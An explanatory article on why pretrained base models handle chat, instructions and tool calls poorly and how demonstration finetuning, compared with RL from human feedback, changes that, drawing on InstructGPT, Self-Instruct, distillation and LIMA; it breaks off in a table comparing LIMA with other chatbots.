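# Why raw pretrained language models converse, follow instructions and use tools poorly, and how far finetuning on demonstrations can fix it

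## How pretraining and demonstration finetuning work

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, but a model that has only been pretrained makes a poor chatbot. In pretraining, the main round of training, the model learns to predict text from the web, books and computer code. The result is a base model, which continues documents. When given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as a quiz sheet would.

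Developers usually address this by training the base model further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the responses they want. Researchers call the method supervised finetuning (SFT), instruction tuning or behaviour cloning; "demonstration finetuning" covers all of these. OpenAI used about 13,000 demonstrations in the first step of training InstructGPT in 2022, and most chat models since have started with the same step. Researchers still disagree about how much the demonstrations teach. They may add a skill, or only bring out one the model learned in pretraining. The model may also pick up the demonstrations' format or tone, or a habit of guessing, without learning the skill.

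### Next-token prediction

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most common words are a single token. Other languages use more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. In their running example, a model predicts the next token after "So long and thanks for", giving "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

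Pretraining compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text goes on with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. Averaging over a text of T tokens gives the next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

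After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the network's prediction error. It repeats this for a very long time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given context in the training text. Suppose a question appears on a hundred web pages and only eight of them go on to answer it. The best prediction then gives an answer a probability of 8%. A model that answered every time would have a higher loss, even if its readers wanted the answer.

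A program generates text by drawing a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the end of the prompt and running the model again on the longer text. This loop produces everything a chatbot writes, both before and after finetuning.

### What a base model does with a request

*How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows how a small base model from the French company Mistral responded to the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The model continued it as a page from a homework-help forum, with a username and ID number, a timestamp from November 2013 and a heading for one answer. The printed output doesn't include any causes of the war. Much larger base models can have the same problem, as Lambert (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with an example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B drifting into web metadata.

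Jurafsky and Martin give an older example from OpenAI's work with GPT-3. Given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog", the model produced "The small dog crossed the road."

A raw pretrained model sometimes answers questions well. If a prompt puts "Q:" before a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and "A:" after it, "Charles" becomes a likely next token, because the web has many question lists in that format. Lack of knowledge therefore can't fully explain the model's failures, which depend largely on what kind of document the prompt resembles.

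### A worked example

A small calculation makes this precise. All the numbers in it are invented. Take the prompt about the small dog, and suppose that in the training text a line like this turns up in only three kinds of document: exercise sheets, forum posts and answer keys. An exercise sheet mostly goes on to the next exercise or leaves a blank. A forum post wanders, though someone may reply with the translation. An answer key nearly always prints it. The probability of the answer is then a sum over the kinds:

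P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(kind | prompt) × P(answer | kind, prompt)

| Kind of document | P(kind given prompt) | P(answer given kind and prompt) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise sheet | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Forum post | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Answer key | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.18 |

The model translates well whenever the document calls for a translation, and yet "Le petit chien" comes out less than one time in five.

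Adding a solved example before the request, such as another English phrase with its French translation, makes a few-shot prompt (strictly a one-shot prompt, since it has one example). Answer keys nearly always contain solved items and exercise sheets rarely do, so the example is evidence that the document is an answer key rather than an exercise sheet. Bayes' rule multiplies each kind of document's share by the probability that such a document would contain the solved example, then rescales the shares to add up to one. If those probabilities are the ones in the table's third column, the answer key's share rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and the exercise sheet's falls from 0.60 to 0.17. The probability of the answer rises from 0.18 to about 0.53, and a second solved example raises it to 0.80.

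More examples push it towards 0.90 but no higher, because in this simple model they only change the weights on the kinds of document. They don't improve how well the model translates when it is continuing an answer key.

The idea behind the calculation comes from Xie and Liang (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. They propose that pretraining forces a model to infer a hidden "concept" behind each document, because a long document keeps to one subject and style, and that examples in a prompt sharpen the same inference. They prove that this works when the training text is a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple random processes that generate sequences. Real web text is not such a mixture, so the proof shows that the mechanism is possible but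 not whether GPT-3 uses it. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) gives the general formula, with an integral in place of the sum, and allows almost any helpful hidden information to count as a concept, which makes the account easy to apply but rather hard to refute.

There is direct evidence from translation, though. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) examined cases where GPT-3 failed to translate from French when given no examples. Often it had not tried to translate, and had instead written another French sentence or a row of blanks, as if for a student to fill in. They then changed the layout of the prompt and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. On Curie, a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's original layout scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9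 with ten. A simple layout, with "French:" before the phrase and "English:" after it, scored 33.3 with no examples. Since this layout scored higher without examples than the original did with ten, the examples were probably not teaching the model French. Reynolds and McDonell conclude that examples mainly help the model locate a task it has already learned.

The result is less clear on the smaller Babbage model, where the bare labels scored 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 for ten examples. On both models, adding one example to the bare labels lowered the score (from 33.3 to 27.6 on Curie). The invented numbers above cannot produce such a drop. Reynolds and McDonell attribute the drop to the model treating the example as the start of a continuous story, whose content should carry over into the next line. In terms of the mixture, one example can raise the share of the wrong kind of document.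 Xie and Liang also found that one example did worse than none in some of their experiments on synthetic text.

Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with incorrect answers can still improve a model's results. This suggests that the examples mainly show the model which task to do and what an answer should look like, rather than teaching it the task.

### Turns, constraints and exact formats

Conversation, instructions and tools go wrong in different ways, and a remedy for one need not help the others.

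A conversation needs turns, and each turn has to end. In answer to rpglover64 (2023), in *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, a forum user named Jozdien showed base GPT-3 answering a question inside a question-and-answer layout. After a few lines it began to repeat itself and to write new questions of its own. As a continuation this is reasonable, since such pages rarely stop after one entry. The same happens with a dialogue: once the assistant's line is over, the likeliest next thing in a transcript is the other speaker's line, and a base model will write that as well. Good prompts help a lot. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe an Anthropic prompt from 2021 with fourteen sample conversations, enough to get a rudimentary assistant out of a base model with no finetuning. (Recent base models have an easier time of it, since their training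 text contains a great many chatbot transcripts.)

An instruction sets conditions on the content of a response, for example that a summary have two sentences and no names. Pretraining includes plenty of summaries, but it has no special penalty for one that runs to three sentences. The loss on that summary is the sum of its tokens' penalties, and the token that breaks the rule counts no more than any other.

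Tool use requires more exact output than conversation does. A tool call is a piece of model output that a program executes, such as a search query. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a prompt for ReAct, a 2023 method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The allowed actions are Search, Lookup and Finish, each followed by its argument in brackets. The program has no way to correct for small errors as a reader would. If a model gets each token of a thirty-token command right 99% of the time (again an invented number), it gets the whole command right only 74% of the time (0.99 to the power of 30). The web also contains little text in any particular tool's format, so the model has few examples to draw on. The model also has to stop after the command and wait for the results. In a written record of a search, the results come right after the command, so a model that keeps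 writing will make some up.

### Training on demonstrations

Demonstration finetuning leaves the loss almost as it was. The model still predicts tokens one at a time and still pays minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. What changes is the text and which part of it counts. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples asks for a Spanish sentence in English, and the response is "It didn't have a laundry facility." The model gets the whole request as context, but only the tokens of the response enter the sum:

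loss = −Σ log P(response token t | prompt, response tokens before t)

Lambert describes the loss for demonstration finetuning as the pretraining loss with the prompt tokens masked out. Developers mask the prompt because they want a model that answers requests, and including the prompt in the loss would also train the model to write them. In a conversation with several turns, they mask all the user's turns.

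A chat template first turns the conversation into a single string. It puts a different marker before each of the system's instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn to show who is speaking. The assistant's turn closes with an end-of-turn token. The loss covers this token because it is part of the response, so the model learns when to give it a high probability. The software around the model stops generation when the token appears; without it, the text could run on past the end of the response. A finetuned model may do much worse when it gets the same words under different markers, because the string no longer looks like the ones it trained on.

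In the worked example, the translation request gave the answer key a share of 0.10 before finetuning. Suppose that training on thousands of demonstrations, in which a request between these markers always gets an answer, raises that share to 0.95. The probability of "Le petit chien" would then be about 0.86, with no examples in the prompt. Finetuning would make permanent the effect that the few-shot prompt had on a single request.

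But unlike a prompt, finetuning also changes the network's weights, so it could in principle raise the 0.90 too and make the model a better translator. People mainly disagree about how often demonstrations do this. Jozdien argued that GPT-3 could follow instructions all along and that finetuning made no qualitative difference. rpglover64, who had asked the question, was not convinced. Marks and colleagues broadly agree with Jozdien. In their account, pretraining supplies a large cast of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into separate features. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the finetuned version, which suggests that the two models share most of their concepts. Finetuning could still build new skills from old concepts,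 and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

A few demonstrations should be enough if they mainly select behavior the model learned in pretraining, but developers need many good ones if demonstrations have to teach new behavior. Good demonstrations take a lot of work to write. For Aya, a multilingual collection, 3,000 volunteers wrote about 204,000 prompts and responses in 65 languages. Developers build most large collections with less work, either by running older datasets through fill-in-the-blank templates or by having another model write the responses (distillation).

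In demonstration finetuning, the demonstrator writes every token the model learns to predict and all the text before it, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning (RL), which often follows, the model writes whole responses itself. The scores may come from a program that checks mathematical answers or from a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. The update then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. RL can therefore push a model away from bad answers, which a set of good demonstrations can't do because it contains none. According to Lambert, finetuning on demonstrations adjusts the model token by token, whereas RL from human feedback uses a judgment of the whole response.

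### Shortcuts

Even demonstrations with no errors can teach a model a shortcut, which is a rule that fits the training examples but isn't the intended skill and gives wrong answers on other inputs. Suppose a developer wants a model to name the larger of two numbers and writes a thousand demonstrations, such as "3 and 8, answer 8" and "12 and 40, answer 40". By accident, the larger number always comes second. A model can then get every example right either by comparing the numbers or by copying the second one. If it has learned to copy, it will answer 4 when given 9 and 4.

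The training loss is the same for both models, because it depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to the response tokens in the training examples, and these are identical for the two models. Neither reducing the loss to zero nor adding a thousand more examples from the same developer, with the same habit, would distinguish them. Testing the models on held-out demonstrations would not help either, because the larger number comes second in those too. Only a prompt for which the two rules give different answers can distinguish the models. Such a prompt is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training examples.

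Low training loss can also mislead because of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on others. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) dropped the mask and finetuned models on the prompt tokens as well as the response. On LIMA, a set of about a thousand demonstrations, this gave a higher training loss on the responses than the usual method, but a lower loss on responses from another collection. The gain was largest where prompts were long, responses short and examples few. The mask is therefore a convention with a good reason behind it, but not always the best choice. Shi's test could detect overfitting because the new responses came from a different source, but it was still a test of prediction, so a model relying on a shortcut that works in both collections would pass.

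For instruction following, the usual precaution is to hold back whole kinds of task from training. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the previous year's draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, explain why holding back one dataset is not enough. Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of some 1,600 tasks, has 25 datasets on textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). The 25th is hardly a new task for a model trained on the other 24. The collection's creators therefore group the tasks into 76 clusters, and a fair test holds back an entire cluster. Even this test reveals only the shortcuts that fail on that cluster.

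## InstructGPT: 13,000 demonstrations written by contractors

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a base model with 175 billion weights in its largest version. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 post presenting InstructGPT, compares it with InstructGPT, a finetuned GPT-3, on a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, such as to explain the theory of gravity or evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT answered in one sentence, about people going to the moon and sending back pictures.

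*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors first wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI finetuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked several model responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used RL to train the finetuned model towards responses with high reward. OpenAI did all of this at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights) and called the models from the last step InstructGPT.

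### Where the first instructions came from

OpenAI needed prompts with plain instructions before it could collect responses, but few of its customers wrote them, since GPT-3 would probably not have followed them. Customers had learned to write the opening of a document and let the model continue it. A typical prompt was a numbered list headed "Baby name ideas for a boy", with two names filled in and a third number left blank.

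The contractors, whom OpenAI calls labelers, therefore wrote the first instructions themselves. For some, they could choose any task they could think of, so long as the tasks varied. For others, they wrote an instruction such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and added several tweets with their answers. They based a third group on the waiting list for OpenAI's service, where applicants had said what they wanted a language model for. To protect the applicants, a separate labeler first turned these plans into vague descriptions of tasks.

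OpenAI finetuned a first model on these demonstrations and offered it to customers in early 2021. Customers began to send instructions once a model would accept them, and OpenAI used their prompts in the later steps. It took prompts only from its Playground, a web page for trying out models, where it warned users that it might train on what they typed. The team removed personal details and near-duplicates, and took at most about 200 prompts from each customer. It also kept some customers' prompts out of the training data so it could test the models on them.

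| Training data | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Prompts for RL | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts in the demonstration set and all the responses. The examples were less varied than the total of about 13,000 suggests. If a labeler wrote one instruction with ten questions and answers, OpenAI could turn it into ten training examples, each ending with a different question after the other nine had been shown with their answers. Ouyang and colleagues don't say how many separate instructions there were.

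The responses were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts the labelers wrote themselves and 88 for customers' prompts. Half of the responses to labelers' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. Multiplying the averages by the number of demonstrations of each kind gives a total of about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels, including the examples that OpenAI held back for validation.

### The contractors and their work

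OpenAI hired about 40 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates marked texts as sensitive or not and ranked model responses by quality, and OpenAI compared their choices with its researchers' choices. Candidates also wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers rated these responses out of seven. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement and an average rating of six, but it used judgment in the final selection, partly to cover a range of topics and cultural groups.

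Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey. Most of these were under 35, about nine in ten had a university degree, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). The contractors had to work out what the user wanted, including things the prompt left unstated, and skip a prompt if they couldn't tell. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

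Ouyang and colleagues print some of the demonstrations. One prompt contains a news article about American unemployment and asks for a positive and a negative trend, each as a bullet point, with precise rules on capitals and full stops. GPT-3 continued the article and invented a quotation from an economist. The labeler wrote two short bullet points, one of which says that jobless claims rose from 860,000 instead of the article's 866,000. Finetuning on this demonstration would train the model to imitate the error along with the correct format.

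### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Labelers compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data wasn't used in training. Plain GPT-3 did worst. GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did better, the model finetuned on demonstrations did better still, and InstructGPT did best. To make the few-shot prompt strong, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best wording, then used the version whose responses the reward model scored highest.

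In direct comparisons between the largest models, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points) over plain GPT-3 and 71% of the time (plus or minus 4) over few-shot GPT-3. They also preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

The evidence that demonstrations beat a good prompt comes from comparing each model with the demonstration-only one, and from labelers' ratings on a scale of one to seven. InstructGPT's win rates alone would not show this, because it beat the demonstration-only model 73% of the time and few-shot GPT-3 about as often.

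The labelers who judged the models had also supplied the training data, which might have favoured InstructGPT. OpenAI therefore hired a second group who had supplied none of that data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

The last step, from demonstrations to RL, rests on the reward model. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model gives each response a score r, and its loss on a pair is

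loss = −log σ(r(better response) − r(worse response))

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the better response scores two points higher, σ is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the penalty is 2.13. RL then trains the language model to maximise

r(response) − β × log[P(response) / P₀(response)]

Here P₀ is the probability the model gave the response before RL. The reward model's scores become unreliable when the model being trained drifts far from its starting point, so the second term, with β set to 0.02, limits that drift. For the final InstructGPT models, OpenAI also mixed in next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text, because RL without it had lowered scores on several public tests.

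RL started from a copy of GPT-3 that had gone through the demonstrations twice, with some pretraining text added. The 73% win rate compares the resulting model with a separately trained demonstration-only model, which had gone through its training data 16 times. RL's starting point probably matters little, since the team tried several and got similar results from most of them.

OpenAI suggested that this training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Finetuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. But a small amount of training can still teach something narrow, so the amount alone doesn't show whether GPT-3 learned new skills.

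Other languages give more direct evidence. At least 96% of the training data was in English. When OpenAI asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French, and InstructGPT wrote the story. Asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote it mostly in English, while still calling the frog a "groda". It had evidently learned to carry out a request in languages it had seldom practised on, though not always to answer in them. (OpenAI chose these prompts to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often it happens.)

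Finetuning on demonstrations also made GPT-3 worse at some things. With no examples in the prompt, the largest model's score on DROP, a reading test whose questions often need arithmetic, fell from 27.5 to 15.8. Its BLEU score for French-to-English translation fell from 38.9 to 36.9. But with a few examples in the prompt, the finetuned model scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3. The model had kept the skill, but finetuning had made it less likely to use that skill when the prompt had no examples.

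### A million public examples

Contractors are expensive, and researchers already had large free collections of instructions, including FLAN, from Google, and T0, from the open collaboration BigScience. Both consist of public datasets for tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering, with templates used to add an instruction to each item. OpenAI finetuned the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, roughly 80 times the number of its own demonstrations.

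The resulting models did clearly worse than the demonstration-only model. The FLAN model won 30% of comparisons against it, and the T0 model won 27%. Labelers rated both about as highly as GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt. More data of the same kind would hardly have helped, because the FLAN model's reward stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute much of this to the choice of tasks. Researchers prefer tasks that a program can grade, so public datasets contain a lot of classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, such as a story about a bear at the beach or five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Such requests have no single right answer to check against, so public datasets contain few of them. Ouyang and colleagues add that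 these datasets lack the variety of real users' inputs, even within one kind of task.

These results are for prompts from OpenAI's customers, with outputs judged by labelers OpenAI had trained. The ranking might well be different on research tasks like those in FLAN and T0.

### Sixteen passes over the same data

After one epoch (a single pass through all the training examples), the model's loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, which is the usual sign of overfitting and normally a reason to stop. OpenAI continued for 16 epochs because the model's outputs kept getting better scores from the reward model and better ratings from labelers.

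Ouyang and colleagues offer no explanation, but a likely one is that most requests have many good responses. Validation loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact words one labeler wrote, while human ratings depend on how good the model's own response is. A model can therefore get better ratings even as its validation loss gets worse.

For example, suppose a prompt has two equally good responses, A and B, and labelers write each half the time. Any other response the model might write is bad.

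| | P(A) | P(B) | P(bad response) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| After 16 epochs | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.55 |

The later model almost never writes bad responses, so users would prefer it. Its loss is higher because it gives nearly all the probability to A, which makes the loss large (−ln 0.05, or about 3.0) whenever the held-out labeler wrote B.

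OpenAI chose its final demonstration-only models by their reward-model scores, because these had predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The rankings used to train the reward model therefore influenced when training stopped, so the demonstration-only models were not purely a product of demonstrations.

### Which model made up facts less often

Ouyang and colleagues stress that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%) on closed-domain tasks, such as summaries, where everything in the response should come from the text in the prompt. The table in OpenAI's post also includes the demonstration-only model, which made up information much less often than either.

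| | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information, closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA: true answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

The first row combines all model sizes, and its figure for InstructGPT is a little lower than the paper's. By either figure, the model after RL made things up more than twice as often as the model trained only on demonstrations.

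The other rows come from the paper's appendix and cover the largest models. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many about popular myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The demonstration-only model did far worse on it than InstructGPT. About half its answers were true, but only 27% were both true and informative. When the prompt also told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 85% of its answers were true but only 21% were both true and informative, evidently because it avoided false statements by saying very little.

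Short answers may explain the closed-domain result too. Half of the demonstrations for labelers' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and a model that learns to answer this briefly has fewer chances to add details that aren't in the source. On a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues found the demonstration-only model was the least toxic but also the least preferred, and they suspected it was giving very short or broken responses. The labelers who ranked responses for the reward model were told to put helpfulness first, which may have led them to favour fuller answers, including some with invented details. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

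*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) argues, as is common, that RL from human feedback can reduce made-up facts because the model no longer has to imitate answers from other sources. InstructGPT's TruthfulQA scores are consistent with that, but its closed-domain scores aren't. Later results are also mixed. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), models that write out long reasoning before they answer made up more facts when trained with only demonstrations or only RL, but fewer when trained with demonstrations followed by RL.

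### Why good demonstrations are scarce

Ranking responses only requires a labeler to read them, while writing a demonstration requires understanding the request, knowing the answer and putting it into words. The OpenAI labeling team that had written 13,000 demonstrations also ranked responses to 33,207 prompts. Each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of about 200,000 comparisons at minimum. Even so, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, to limit costs. Ouyang and colleagues give no price per demonstration, but they say that data collection and training together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

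Forty people also can't cover everything that customers might ask. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. The model also had trouble with requests that set several conditions at once, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. A developer can write demonstrations only for the gaps it has discovered.

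Some tasks require expertise that labelers lack. OpenAI generally told labelers to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise, and few could have written good demonstrations of difficult programming or medicine. Even a request that looks easy can get a poor demonstration. One labeler-written prompt asked for an explanation of the lump people feel in the chest when anxious, simple enough for a five-year-old. The labeler who answered it brought in the glottis, the vagus nerve, adrenaline and cortisol. Finetuning on this response trains a model to use technical terms when asked to explain something to a five-year-old.

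*A Survey of Large Language Models* notes that people can judge responses that are better than any they could write. Rankings therefore have an advantage that more careful writing can't remove, because a model that imitates demonstrations perfectly is only as good as the people who wrote them. OpenAI drew much the same conclusion. Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's lead author, told Scale (2022), which had supplied some of the labelers, that his team still used supervised learning but no longer as its main tool.

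### Self-Instruct: a base model writes its own demonstrations

Developers without OpenAI's contractors or customers needed a cheaper source of demonstrations. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own. GPT-3 needed demonstrations because it followed instructions poorly, but the procedure relies throughout on its ability to continue a list of tasks, or of tasks with answers, much as it continued the list of baby names.

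1. The researchers and their colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example of it. These formed the first pool.
2. A program drew eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model once it had written some, and put them in a prompt as a list. GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions.
3. A second few-shot prompt asked GPT-3 whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of answers.
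4. For other tasks, GPT-3 wrote an input, if the task needed one, and then the output. For classification it wrote the possible answers first and then an input to fit each.
5. The program threw out instructions that overlapped too much with any in the pool, or that mentioned things like images, which GPT-3 could not handle. It also removed examples with obvious faults, such as an output that merely repeated the input. The rest went into the pool, and the process began again.

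Step 4 reverses the order to correct a bias. When GPT-3 wrote inputs first for a task such as detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly every answer was "correct". A model finetuned on such data could learn to give that answer regardless of the input. Starting from the answer "incorrect" makes GPT-3 write a sentence with a mistake.

The procedure produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable, and 54% of the examples were sound in every part.

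Wang and colleagues then finetuned GPT-3 on this data for two epochs and tested it on 119 held-out tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, the task collection described in the previous section. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 finetuned on T0 data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 finetuned on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
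| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 finetuned on Super-NaturalInstructions data | 49.5 |

Part of the 33-point rise must come from stopping on time rather than from greater ability. GPT-3 often repeated itself and ran on past the end of its answer, and extra text lowers the score. T5-LM, which also had no instruction training and has only 11 billion weights, scored 25.7 on the same tasks, nearly four times GPT-3's score, and it is hard to believe that it understood them that much better.

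The table also includes a comparison missing from OpenAI's experiment with FLAN and T0. On research tasks, GPT-3 finetuned on other research tasks beat InstructGPT by almost nine points. Wang and colleagues then wrote 252 new instructions of the kind ordinary users might send, on subjects such as email, social media and programming, and rated the responses themselves. On these, the Self-Instruct model did much better than GPT-3 finetuned on either research collection, and its share of acceptable answers was only 5 percentage points below InstructGPT's. Each kind of training data therefore worked best on requests that resembled it.

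In these tests, Wang and colleagues compared their model with text-davinci-001, a version of InstructGPT that OpenAI sold to customers, because they considered it closest to finetuning on human demonstrations. According to the forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had trained it on the same human feedback as the RL model in the InstructGPT paper, but without RL. The result therefore shows that a base model's own demonstrations can come close to those of paid contractors, but not that they can replace rankings and RL. OpenAI's later versions did better on the 252 instructions.

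How could data with so many errors work at all? Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct. If finetuning mainly tells a base model to carry out the request and then stop, an attempt with a wrong answer can teach that almost as well as a correct one. The effect of adding data fits this account. On the 252 instructions, gains almost levelled off after 16,000 generated instructions, and on Super-NaturalInstructions after only a few hundred. (LIMA, a later experiment, tested whether a thousand careful demonstrations are enough.)

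Correct answers still helped. Wang and colleagues kept their instructions and inputs but had a stronger model, text-davinci-003, write new outputs. GPT-3 did 10% better when finetuned on these outputs than when finetuned on its own. Self-Instruct's data also contains few unusual tasks, because GPT-3 is most likely to generate tasks that are common in its pretraining text. Wang and colleagues therefore expected weaker results on unusual requests.

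### Stronger models as authors

By 2025 developers were using this kind of distillation for long reasoning as well as short answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek finetuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on solutions from its reasoning model R1, using a set of about 800,000 samples. That is over sixty times as many samples as InstructGPT had demonstrations. A single sample can also run to thousands of tokens, compared with a few dozen for a labeler's demonstration, so a team of forty could not have written the set.

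Demonstrations written by a stronger model are not limited by a contractor's ability, but the model trained on them may copy the style of the answers without their accuracy. Researchers soon found this problem in models that imitated ChatGPT. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared DeepSeek's distilled models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions from the same families on three tests of whether models make up facts. The distilled models made up more facts, despite their training on worked solutions.

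Demonstrations can still be too expensive when a developer needs a very specific kind. For *Features as Rewards* (2026), researchers wanted Google's Gemma 3 12B, which was already instruction-trained, to correct its own false statements. They first finetuned it on examples of corrections. This helped, but in one of their two test settings it reduced false statements less than a third as much as RL did. The comparison is rough because it comes from a single training run without a full evaluation. The researchers gave up on demonstrations partly because of the weak early results and partly because of the "exorbitant costs" of collecting enough to match the amount of data they used for RL.

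## LIMA: whether a thousand demonstrations are enough

Most of Self-Instruct's 52,000 instructions added little, so a developer might need far fewer if each one were good. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by finetuning Meta's LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion weights, on just 1,000 demonstrations, without rankings or RL. The name stands for "Less Is More for Alignment", where alignment means turning a base model into an assistant.

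### The thousand examples

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

The community websites supplied 750 examples. Zhou and colleagues wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, editing some slightly, though they describe all 250 as manually written.

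A program picked highly rated Stack Exchange questions and their top answers, keeping only answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters that weren't in the first person. The researchers chose the Reddit examples by hand because jokes often get the most votes there. They wrote their own answers in a consistent tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. As a result, the prompts varied widely, but the responses read as if one assistant had written them. The researchers also wrote thirteen toxic or malicious prompts and answered them with full or partial refusals.

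The table's figures imply that LIMA's thousand responses total about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than the roughly 620,000 in InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently and Meta cut off very long examples. More than half of LIMA's total comes from wikiHow articles.

Training ran for 15 epochs. As had happened at OpenAI, the loss on held-out text rose while the responses got better. The researchers therefore ignored the loss and chose a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

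### Against the chatbots of April 2023

The test had 300 prompts, 230 from a second group of the researchers and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside another model's and chose the better one, or marked neither as significantly better.

| Other model | LIMA better, or neither | Other model better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% | 35% |

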